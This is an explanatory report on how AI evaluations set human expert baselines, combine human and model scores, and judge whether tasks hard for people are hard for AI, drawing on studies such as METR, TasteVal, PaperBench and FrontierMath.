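People may keep more of an advantage over AI when they work without feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the experts had seen their scores as they worked, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who hadn't. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

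Evaluators can also fairly compare AI and experts at equal cost instead of equal hours. In TasteVal, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly for about 75 hours of the expert's time. For the price of one human attempt, an evaluator could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. That comparison would be more useful to a laboratory deciding how to spend its research budget, and it would favour AI even more.

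### Web access and AI assistance

Baseliners usually score higher when they can search the web, especially on factual questions, and AI assistance can raise their scores further. PaperBench's baseliners could use ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, so their 41.4% is a score for researchers with AI assistance. That assistance may have included o1, the model they outscored.

Other evaluations set different limits on the tools experts can use. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT with 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Participants could search the web and write programs but couldn't use generative AI. In TasteVal, an AI agent wrote everyone's code, but the experts had to design and interpret their experiments without AI.

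Evaluators are finding it harder to recruit professionals who will work without AI. METR (2026) reports this problem in an update on its study of experienced open-source developers. The developers choose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each, so the tasks without AI serve as a human baseline. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. METR started a second round in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but a growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI.

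Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

In the second round of METR's study, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real time saving is probably larger, because the study was missing the developers and tasks that AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

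Refusals like these would distort an expert baseline too, but it is hard to predict whether they would raise or lower it. Developers who still agree to work unaided may be in better practice at it, which would raise the baseline above what a typical professional could now reach alone. If the keenest users of AI are also the strongest programmers, losing them would lower the baseline. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a fixed set of tasks for everyone. Fixed tasks would stop people from holding back tasks they dread, but people could still decline to take part.

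Letting baseliners use AI makes recruitment easier but changes what the comparison means. The comparison is useful to an employer who wants to know whether a model could replace a professional, because the professional uses AI at work. Testing whether a new model can do what people previously did alone requires baseliners who work without AI. If baseliners can use the model being tested, they can submit its answer unchanged, so the model can beat them only when their changes make the answer worse.

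A human baseline set with AI assistance also goes out of date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* favours human baselines partly because human performance is a steadier reference point than the best current model. That advantage disappears if each new model raises the baseliners' scores.

### Pay, preparation and tuning

When baseliners make little effort, AI looks better by comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a baseline from people with too little time, poor tools or weak incentives may be artificially low, which could lead developers to overstate a model's risk. In an advertisement, the same mistake would overstate the model's usefulness. A company gains from a weak baseline when it wants to sell a model, and from a strong one when it wants to show that the model is too limited to be dangerous. Since it may want to do both, it should describe its baseliners' incentives whatever the result.

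Pay varies a lot between evaluations. In the FrontierMath competition, the best team won $1,000, and participants outside the top three teams received $150 for four and a half hours, or about $33 an hour. TasteVal's cost figures value an expert's time at $119 an hour. The mathematicians may still have tried just as hard, because people who enter mathematics competitions tend to want to win. Neither evaluation varied pay alone, so the results don't show how much pay affects scores.

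Preparation probably affects the baseline too. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to spend between 4 and 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before seeing the full problem. The model had already been trained on much of that literature, so without the review the experts would have started at a greater disadvantage. The review presumably raised the baseline, which makes the model's win more impressive.

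A model's score depends partly on the instructions and software that evaluators give it. In PaperBench's basic set-up, models could end a task early, and most of them often did. Starace and colleagues then tried a version that removed this option and told models to work in small steps. On the full benchmark, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which reversed their ranking. They compared o1 with people using the version where it scored higher, so o1 would probably have lost by more in the basic set-up.

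More computing may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn built a version of their software that made Claude Opus 5.0 do much more reasoning before it could wait for an experiment to finish. The model became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more to run, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to look for a set-up that brings out a model's abilities, because a poor prompt reveals little about them. It also warns against overfitting, or tuning the set-up so closely to one test that the score overstates the model's general ability. Expert baselines need the same care. An evaluator who spends weeks tuning a model but gives experts an afternoon and an unfamiliar web form is comparing the model's best performance with the experts' ordinary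 performance.

### How evaluators combine results

The way human results are combined can matter as much as any of these choices. About forty people took part in the FrontierMath competition, in eight teams of four or five. They were either mathematics undergraduates with exceptional records or experts with (or working towards) a graduate degree. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the 23 problems, more than the average team's 19%. But it was well behind the teams' combined score of 35%, which counts every problem that at least one team solved.

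The model solved five problems, and the average team solved between four and five. Eight problems were solved by at least one team. The model's lead over the average team was less than one problem, which is far too small to show which was better. The model solved none of the problems that all eight teams failed to solve.

Epoch AI points out that neither human figure is ideal. The average is probably too low, because no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it is too generous, because it gives people up to eight attempts and the model only one. Epoch AI's best guess for the human baseline on these problems was 20% to 30%.

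Research-level problems also made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the human figures rose to 30% for the average team and 52% for any team. But the same adjustment predicted that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, and it had actually scored 19%. If the adjustment inflates the human figures by the same proportion, they should be about 15% and 27%.

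PaperBench and TasteVal also take the best human result, but on each task separately:

| Comparison | Human figure | AI figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, average team | Mean of eight teams | One attempt per problem | AI ahead, 22% to 19% |
| FrontierMath, any team | Problems that at least one of eight teams solved | One attempt per problem | People ahead, 35% to 22% |
| PaperBench | Best of three attempts per paper | Average of three runs | People ahead, 41.4% to 26.6% |
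| TasteVal | Best of at least two attempts per problem | Average of six runs | AI ahead, 2.3 times as efficient |

PaperBench recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and let them choose the papers they felt most confident about. Three people attempted each paper. After a week, Starace and colleagues extended only the best of the three attempts to 48 hours. One of the other two might have scored higher given the same time, in which case the baseline is lower than a true best of three. But the baseline is probably much higher than the average PhD holder would have scored.

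Taking the best attempt on each task also makes the baseline a composite of several experts. No single researcher achieved all eight of the best results that make up TasteVal's baseline, so a model that loses to it could still be better than every individual. A model that beats it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, would beat the average expert by a wider margin. However, the best of two or three people on a task is still a long way from the best in the world.

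The effect of the baseline on a forecast depends on what the evaluator measures. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months, so a model would pass a baseline twice as strong only about three months later. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months, so on that measure the delay would be more than a year.

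### Five experts and one model

Suppose five experts score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80 on a test, and a model scores 55. An evaluator could defend any of these headlines:

| Aggregation rule | Human baseline | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44 | "AI outperforms the average expert" |
| Median | 40 | "AI outperforms the typical expert" |
| Share of experts beaten | 4 of 5 | "AI outperforms 80% of experts" |
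| Best expert | 80 | "AI falls far short of the top expert" |
| Questions that any expert answered | At least 80 | "Experts together still know much more than AI" |
| Mean with its 95% interval | About 15 to 73 | "No clear difference between AI and experts" |

The interval in the last row shows how little five people reveal about experts in general. The standard deviation of their scores is 23. Dividing it by the square root of five gives a standard error of 10.3, and for a sample of five the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean:

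44 ± 2.78 × 10.3 = 44 ± 28.6

The data are therefore compatible with a true expert average of 60, which is higher than the model's score. With 20 experts and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from about 33 to just under 55, and the model's score would fall just outside it. The calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the model's score.

The headline "AI outperforms 80% of experts" is no better supported than the others, although it sounds more precise. If the model beats four of five randomly chosen experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts it would beat runs from 28% to 99%.

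One person's absence can also change the result. Without the expert who scored 80, the mean and median would both be 35 and the best score would be 50. The headline could then be "AI outperforms every expert tested", although the model hadn't improved.

The best expert score depends heavily on how many people the evaluator recruits. If the evaluator had picked only one of these five experts at random, the baseline would have been 44 on average. The better of two would have averaged 58, the best of three 67, and the best of all five is 80. The model's score of 55 is above the first of these figures and below the rest. "Better than the best expert" therefore means little unless the evaluator also states how many experts there were.

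The right rule depends on the question. The mean or median suits someone who would otherwise hire one professional without knowing who is best. The best score suits a claim that AI has overtaken all human experts, though that claim needs far more than five people. Evaluators should apply the same rule to the model as to people. If they use the best of five experts, they should compare it with the best of five runs. With a sample this small, the simplest solution is to publish every score so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. A summary can still be short enough for a newspaper: "The model scored 55. Five experts scored between 20 and 80, with an average of 44."

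### What evaluators should report

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough for reliable comparisons, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. For the review, they drew up a checklist that other researchers can also use to design, run and report their own baselines.

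*STREAM (ChemBio)* bases many of its baseline requirements on the work of Wei and colleagues. Evaluators should calculate in advance how many people they need to detect a difference that matters (a power calculation). They should recruit in a way that avoids bias and disclose any that remains, for example if all the experts come from one research group. They should use the same statistics to report results for people and models. They should also disclose whether people took a shortened test or answered only questions in their own field.

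The standard also covers effort. A developer must at least state how much time the baseliners had and which resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how it motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, and whether anything went wrong, such as signs that people weren't trying. These details would let a reader spot a weak baseline. For example, if experts had an hour per question but typically spent four minutes, their low score is poor evidence that the questions are hard.

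*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the standard and found noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could make easy improvements by copying their competitors' best practices. Most of the missing information about a baseline would take almost no effort to publish, because whoever ran the baseline must already know how many people took part and what they were paid.

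### Cost and delay

Improving a human baseline is expensive, unlike improving how it is reported. TasteVal's 24 expert attempts cost $9,123 each, or about $219,000 in total. Running Claude Opus 5.5 six times on each of the seven problems it didn't refuse cost about $12,000. Small companies and academic groups can't easily pay for that many expert attempts. The International Network advises evaluators to make human baselines statistically robust but also to weigh thoroughness against cost, and these two pieces of advice often conflict.

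However, an evaluator can reuse a baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the same experts, so the baseline cost about $11,000 per model, roughly what it cost to run the best model. A developer that tests every new release on the same tasks would also spread the cost over those releases.

The rapid progress of AI is a more serious objection, because models may have far surpassed the experts by the time a six-month baseline is finished. Soon after tasks are released, they can also become too easy to distinguish the best models, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges about Time Horizon 1.1. Evaluators can delay this, as TasteVal does, by choosing problems on which scores can go well above expert level and keeping those problems private.

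*STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts that a human baseline is sometimes too expensive, or pointless because weaker models have already far outscored experts. A developer who leaves it out should explain why and offer another reference point, such as a score that a panel of specialists agreed in advance would be worrying. Comparing a new model only with older ones is riskier, because each improvement may look small even as the models become dangerous in absolute terms.

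Evaluators can also save money by giving people only some of the tasks, as PaperBench did with 4 of its 20 papers, but those tasks may be easier or harder than the full test. The problems in the FrontierMath competition were harder on average than those in the full benchmark, and Epoch AI couldn't convincingly correct for the difference. Choosing tasks at random within each difficulty level, in the same proportions as the full test, would avoid most of that problem.

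Evaluators can also save money by recruiting in stages. The five experts in the example are too few to show whether a model that scores 55 is better than the average expert, but they would be enough for a model that scores 95, which is far above the interval. An evaluator could start with five people and pay for another fifteen only if the model's score falls inside the interval. The evaluator should fix this rule in advance and adjust the intervals for the second look at the data, because checking the results twice increases the probability of finding a difference that is due to chance.

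## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI

Evaluators time professionals on tasks and label tasks by the experience they require because they expect a task's difficulty for people to indicate how capable an AI must be to complete it. If a task takes a professional eight hours, or requires ten years of experience, a model that completes it should be more capable than one that can complete only ten-minute tasks or tasks suited to a first-year professional. That follows only if the order of difficulty for people predicts the order for AI.

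There is good evidence, at least in software, that AI success falls on average as tasks get harder for people, with plenty of exceptions. The evidence is poor that a model that fails one task also fails every task people find harder. It is also poor for comparisons between fields, such as the claim that a legal task that takes people eight hours is about as hard for AI as an eight-hour programming task.

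### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

Exam designers estimate difficulty with item response theory, a statistical model that infers how hard each question is, and how able each test-taker is, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a simple version:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (ability − difficulty)

Here p is the chance of success, and β determines how sharply that chance changes with the gap between ability and difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. If β is 1, with natural logarithms, a test-taker one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one who is one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time.

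Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from how often a sample of test-takers gets it wrong, so a different sample can produce a different difficulty. Suppose a test has two questions, one asking for the product of 48,271 and 90,436 and the other for the name of an animal in a photograph. Schoolchildren without a pen would find the multiplication very hard and the photograph trivial, while pocket calculators would show the opposite pattern. Both sets of difficulties would be correct for their own population. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, raise this as a problem for AI evaluation, because the estimates depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks the researchers included.

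METR's time horizon formula resembles the one above, but it measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time a task takes people, whereas item response theory would infer difficulty from AI results. An experience label uses years of experience in the same way. Both therefore use a task's difficulty for people as its difficulty for AI.

### Longer tasks are harder for AI on average

For each task in METR's original suite, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rate over all the models they tested and compared it with the logarithm of the time people took. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, with a correlation of about −0.9, far stronger than any link between experience and job performance. Human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates (the main text of the paper gives roughly 80%). Models also tended to solve the same tasks, with an average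 correlation of 0.73, so it makes sense to call a task hard for AI in general.

Part of that strength comes from the range of tasks. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours, over 100,000 times as long. Age predicts height very well between birth and 18 but hardly at all among people in their thirties. Similarly, the time people take can help predict that rewriting a trading tool is harder for AI than picking out a file name, but be little use for ranking a 40-minute task against an hour-long one.

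The newest models show a similar pattern in at least one very different kind of task. *FlowBench* (2026) consists of questions about where objects are after something in a scene has moved. People got 87% right on questions about relations, such as which object is closer, but only 71% on questions involving a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another. GPT-6 Astra scored 94% and 86%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90% and 81%. Both models beat people on both kinds of question but, like people, did worse on the threshold questions. With only two categories, though, the order of difficulty had an even chance of matching by luck.

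### Equal steps for people are not equal steps for AI

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item response theory to infer each task's difficulty for AI and a flexible curve to model how that difficulty rises with human time.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both jumps are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The curve also predicted results for tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

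They don't explain the flat stretch, but it may be partly due to the time people spend reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which makes a short task longer without making it much harder for AI.

The correction matters most for models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the curve give almost the same results. The abilities Nguyen and Fithian inferred also match METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling, so METR's chart ranks models well even where its minutes are misleading. The bigger worry is tasks longer than about 30 hours, where nobody has enough data to draw the curve. The curve could flatten again or become steeper there, and a formula that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal the change.

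### Single tasks

Averages hide large differences between tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take people the same amount of time "vary widely in difficulty for models". Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted the same task several times, it always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, while the straight-line formula predicts about 60%. So whether a particular system can do a particular task depends largely on something that human time doesn't capture.

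This makes the choice of tasks important, especially when there are few. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025, pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models of that year were improving. If two of those 14 had suited AI less well, a model's success rate in that range would have dropped by 14 percentage points.

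People and models agree even less about which puzzles are hard. *CREATE* (2026) compared people with eleven models on visual puzzles in which the solver has to find a shared concept. Of 80 puzzles, people and at least one model solved 30, only people solved 26, only models solved 9, and nobody solved 15. At least one model therefore solved 54% of the puzzles that people could do and 38% of those that people couldn't. The harder participants rated a puzzle, the less often other people tended to solve it (a rank correlation of −0.76). The correlation between rated difficulty and the number of models that solved the puzzle was only −0.33.

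An evaluator who knows that a puzzle is hard for people should expect models to do somewhat worse on it, but without much confidence.

### Differences between fields

METR compared nine existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web page. In early 2025, a model would probably have solved a mathematics problem that takes a person half an hour but failed to fill in web forms that take just as long. Computer-use horizons were about two years behind the others and growing about as fast, so the gap in minutes has surely changed since.

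In some fields, task length hardly affected AI success. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate of decline, its success would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Running time is a poor measure of human effort because a person can skip to the relevant scene. METR therefore also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Success fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the true decline could be zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos need no more reasoning steps than questions about short ones.

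Office work seems closer to video than to software in this respect. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to rate answers from 41 models to 6,648 O*NET tasks. An answer succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% did. Compared with a task at that success rate, one that takes people ten times as long had a success rate only 6.6 percentage points lower. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's software data, the slope was −1.08 instead of −0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate to 34% for the same tenfold increase in task length.

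METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the time a task takes people raises the odds of failure by less than 28%, because a time horizon then means little. In the O*NET data, a doubling raises the odds of failure by about 8%.

Some of this flatness probably comes from the method. Workers estimated the human times, and random errors in those estimates would hide part of the true decline. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's results, while the spread METR found in its own researchers' estimates implies a typical error of about a factor of two. The answers were also limited to 700 words, so a reader may accept a sensible 600-word plan for a week-long project even though the plan represents much less than a week's work.

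In school exams, too, subjects that are hard for people can be easy for a model. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked eighteen Vietnamese exams by the average mark of human candidates and by the marks of several models. Mathematics was the hardest exam for people, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. The rank correlation between this model's marks and the human averages was 0.04, though eighteen exams are too few to rule out a true correlation of about 0.4. The human averages also depend on which students sit each exam. Even so, an examiner who relied on them would have wrongly expected this model to do worst in mathematics.

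### Easy tasks that AI fails

People who can do the hard tasks in a field can usually do the easier ones. A surgeon who can transplant a kidney, for example, can also stitch a cut. Saying that someone works "at expert level" therefore implies that they can do the easier tasks too, and readers naturally assume the same about AI.

In 2024, several of the *General Scales* researchers reported in *Nature* that language models still made mistakes on questions people find easy, even as they got better at hard ones. More recent models make far fewer such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently,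 over repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

These numbers probably make the models look less reliable on easy questions than they are. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. The benchmark therefore shows that such failures persist, but not how often an ordinary user would see one.

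Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Other recent tests have found the same weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), no model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right, even though overall scores had risen. *TuringSpace* (2026) traced the causes of 380 failures on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Models misjudged depth in 152 of them, for example by choosing the nearest glass as the fullest because it looked the largest. Bad planning caused only 12. The puzzles may require depth perception more often than planning, so the ratio doesn't measure how good models are at each. But an experience label would give depth perception no weight, because people judge depth well without professional training.

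### What years of experience supply

Years in a profession give people several different things, and some of these are much cheaper for AI than others.

AI models learn facts easily if enough has been written about them. People need years to learn the facts of a field because they read slowly and forget, whereas a model takes in far more text during training than anyone could read. On GPQA Diamond, the best models now clearly outscore PhD holders. How hard a factual question is for people still partly predicts how hard it is for models. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), all five models did slightly worse on harder clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and much worse on the final clues. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports average accuracy of 60% on beginner questions in French trivia, 52% on intermediate questions and 48% on expert questions.

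In the trivia results, however, models did little better than guessing on their weakest topics at every level, including beginner level, while the scores of five French speakers fell gradually from easy questions to hard ones. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* suggests that difficulty for models may depend on how much their training data contains about a topic. If so, a beginner-level question about an obscure topic would be harder for AI than an expert-level question about a famous one.

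Practised procedures are easy for AI to learn when a computer can check the result. A model can attempt thousands of programming or mathematics problems during training and learn from which attempts passed. This resembles the deliberate practice that Ericsson described, but without the fatigue that limited violinists to a few hours a day. METR warns that benchmarks overrepresent such tasks, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Procedures that depend on precise physical or visual control have been harder for AI to learn. In one computer-use benchmark, its creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, although office workers learn to click accurately in their first week.

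Tacit judgement is harder to assess, because evaluators can't easily write a test for knowledge that experts can't put into words. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, and did especially badly when they lacked clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. They improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so this kind of judgement seems hard for AI at any given time but not impossible.

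Knowledge of a workplace is hard to acquire unless someone writes it down, as Kwa and colleagues found when they compared contractors with maintainers. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information into each request, so their 60% success rate applies to work that required no unwritten knowledge.

People get faster with experience, but speed comes easily to AI models, which can produce in minutes a document that takes a professional most of a day. Human time is therefore a misleading measure of how hard a task is for AI when the task is long only because it involves a lot of reading or typing. Length matters more when each step depends on the one before, because an early mistake can then ruin everything that follows.

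A label such as "ten years of experience" can cover very different mixtures of skills. Suppose a tax adviser needs ten years to learn the treaties between forty countries, and also ten years to learn to sense which clients are hiding income. Both skills would get the same label. A model might well answer questions about the treaties better than any adviser, yet lack the information that a particular client always gets vague before admitting something.

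### Tests of schooling and training

Anthropic (2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether work that needs more education is harder for AI. For the January 2026 edition of its *Economic Index*, it had Claude rate a million conversations from November 2025 on Claude.ai, its consumer service. Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that required less than a high school education and 66% of those that required a college degree, so the level of education required seems to have made very little difference.

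The measure is weak, though. The schooling figure is the number of years someone would need to understand the user's request, not to do the task. "Should I accept this settlement?" takes little schooling to understand but perhaps twenty years of legal practice to answer well. Claude also estimated the schooling and judged its own success, so an error it couldn't recognise would count as a success. And because users choose what to ask, if they mostly bring Claude the college-level work they expect it to handle, its success rate on such work will look too high.

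Task length made a bigger difference in the same report. Among requests that businesses sent through Anthropic's API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more. The decline was much slower on Claude.ai, where people can correct mistakes and add missing details as they go. Anthropic estimates that the success rate would fall to 50% at 3.5 hours through the API and at about 19 hours on Claude.ai. Users' help during the task probably explains some of that gap, and their choice of tasks probably explains some of the rest.

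Longer tasks often require more education, so a fair test has to compare tasks of similar length. Mertens and colleagues report the average task length and success rate for each group of occupations, which makes a rough version of this test possible.

| Occupations | Average task length | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 63.9% |
| Production | 3.3 hours | 67.9% |
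| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 3.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% |
| Community and social service | 11.2 hours | 61.5% |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 hours | 68.4% |

Healthcare practitioners usually train for years longer than office staff, but AI did about equally well on the written work of both. Legal work fits much better with the idea that training matters, since AI's success rate was almost 19 percentage points lower on legal tasks than on construction tasks of similar length. However, the construction tasks are only those that a text model could help with, such as reports and estimates, and lawyers may be stricter markers. Fields differ too much and in too many ways for this comparison to reveal an effect of training.

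None of these studies separates years of experience from task length. Mertens and colleagues could get closer by adding each occupation's Job Zone, O*NET's measure of required preparation, to their analysis, though Job Zones describe occupations rather than individual tasks. AISI could test the question more directly, because it has given the same cyber tasks both an experience label and a length in hours. It could check whether models do worse on expert-level tasks than on apprentice-level tasks that take people equally long. If they don't, the experience label doesn't help predict how hard a task is for AI once its length is known.

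### Rating several demands instead of one

Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe (annotated demand levels) method replaces the single label with a profile of ratings on 18 scales, one for each demand. A written rubric describes what each level of a demand looks like, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much of it there is, which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions marked as one question are harder to get completely right than a single addition, but they need no better arithmetic.

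In a well-known test from child psychology, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box. The child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for this question on the scale for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. This profile shows what kind of system would fail the question, which a person's rating of it as easy or hard would not.

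The method also gives each AI system an ability level on every scale, based on how its success changes as tasks demand more on that scale. In an example from the paper, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing them scale by scale predicts failure, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. Comparing the averages would predict success, because the average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25.

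Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions and tested 15 language models. Predictions based on the profiles were more accurate than those from systems trained directly on the question text, especially for new kinds of task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes how other researchers have since used the profiles to predict when a model will fail.

ADeLe uses a language model to assign the levels, and that model may misjudge the same demands that other language models struggle with. None of the scales measures knowledge of a particular workplace, which is one of the hardest things for AI to acquire. The 18 numbers are also harder for a minister to remember than "ten years of experience". An evaluator could keep the simple label and add the one or two highest demands, such as "ten-year task, mainly specialist recall". Readers would then know whether those ten years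 go mainly into learning something that is easy for AI.

### Ordering tasks within one field

AISI could reply that most of these problems don't affect its labels, because the labels only have to put cyber tasks in roughly the right order. Ten years in cybersecurity doesn't have to equal ten years in law. The success rates by level suggest that the order is roughly right.

Task length provides a test of this defence, because researchers have measured its effect within many fields. Suppose one task takes people ten times as long as another, and a model succeeds at exactly one of them. If human time did not help predict which tasks are harder for the model, the successful one would be the shorter task half of the time. The table shows how often it would be the shorter task given the slopes that Mertens and colleagues report, assuming that the two results are independent.

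| Tasks | Slope per tenfold increase in length | Chance that the model succeeded at the shorter task |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | −1.08 | 75% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | −0.29 | 57% |
| Business and financial occupations | −0.18 | 54% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | −0.06 | 51% |
| Legal occupations | 0.07 | 48% |

The legal figure is based on only 600 ratings and could easily be as high as 58%. The healthcare figure is based on more than 5,000, so the slope for healthcare is unlikely to be as steep as the one for computing.

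The first two rows are a problem for this defence because they describe nearly the same field. METR's tasks mostly have answers a program can check, and their human times were largely measured, whereas the O*NET tasks are more open-ended and workers estimated the times. So comparing tasks within one field isn't enough. The tasks probably also need to be of the same kind and judged in the same way.

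The answer also depends on how human difficulty is measured. METR found no significant relationship, in a set of real freelance programming jobs, between the price a client paid and whether OpenAI's o1 could do the job. Clients presumably pay more for work that needs more time or skill, but they also pay more for urgent work.

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are much more like METR's than like office work, because they are self-contained and have a checkable answer. The labels therefore plausibly put them in a useful order, especially if the levels are far apart. With METR's slope, a hundredfold difference in human time raises the chance in the table from 75% to 90%. For computing occupations, it rises only from 57% to 64%. An evaluator who wanted to label open-ended security work, such as advising a hospital on which risks to accept, would have to test the order from scratch.

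## Expert percentiles and employee roles as capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which people agree to treat an AI system differently. A company might promise tighter security once a model reaches it. Companies and researchers have to describe a threshold before any system reaches it, so they often compare it to human workers, using descriptions such as "as good as the top tenth of professionals" or "able to do a junior colleague's job".

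### A percentile of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known percentile scale in *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
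| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

The paper rates narrow and general systems separately. In 2023 it placed the grammar checker Grammarly at the expert level for narrow systems and ChatGPT at the emerging level for general ones.

Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the paper's example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English, which includes both novelists and people who write only text messages. In a profession, the skilled adults could be everyone with a licence or only those who specialise in the task, and the choice can change a system's level.

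Suppose a country has 1,000 licensed doctors, 50 of them heart specialists, and all 1,000 take a test on reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. An AI system outscores 920 of the 950 other doctors but only 10 of the 50 specialists.

| Skilled adults | People outscored | Share | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All licensed doctors | 930 of 1,000 | 93% | Expert |
| Heart specialists | 10 of 50 | 20% | Emerging |

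The right comparison group depends on how the system will be used. A rural clinic with no specialist would want to know whether the system reads electrocardiograms better than nearly all general doctors. A hospital that wants to stop paying cardiologists to read electrocardiograms should use the second row.

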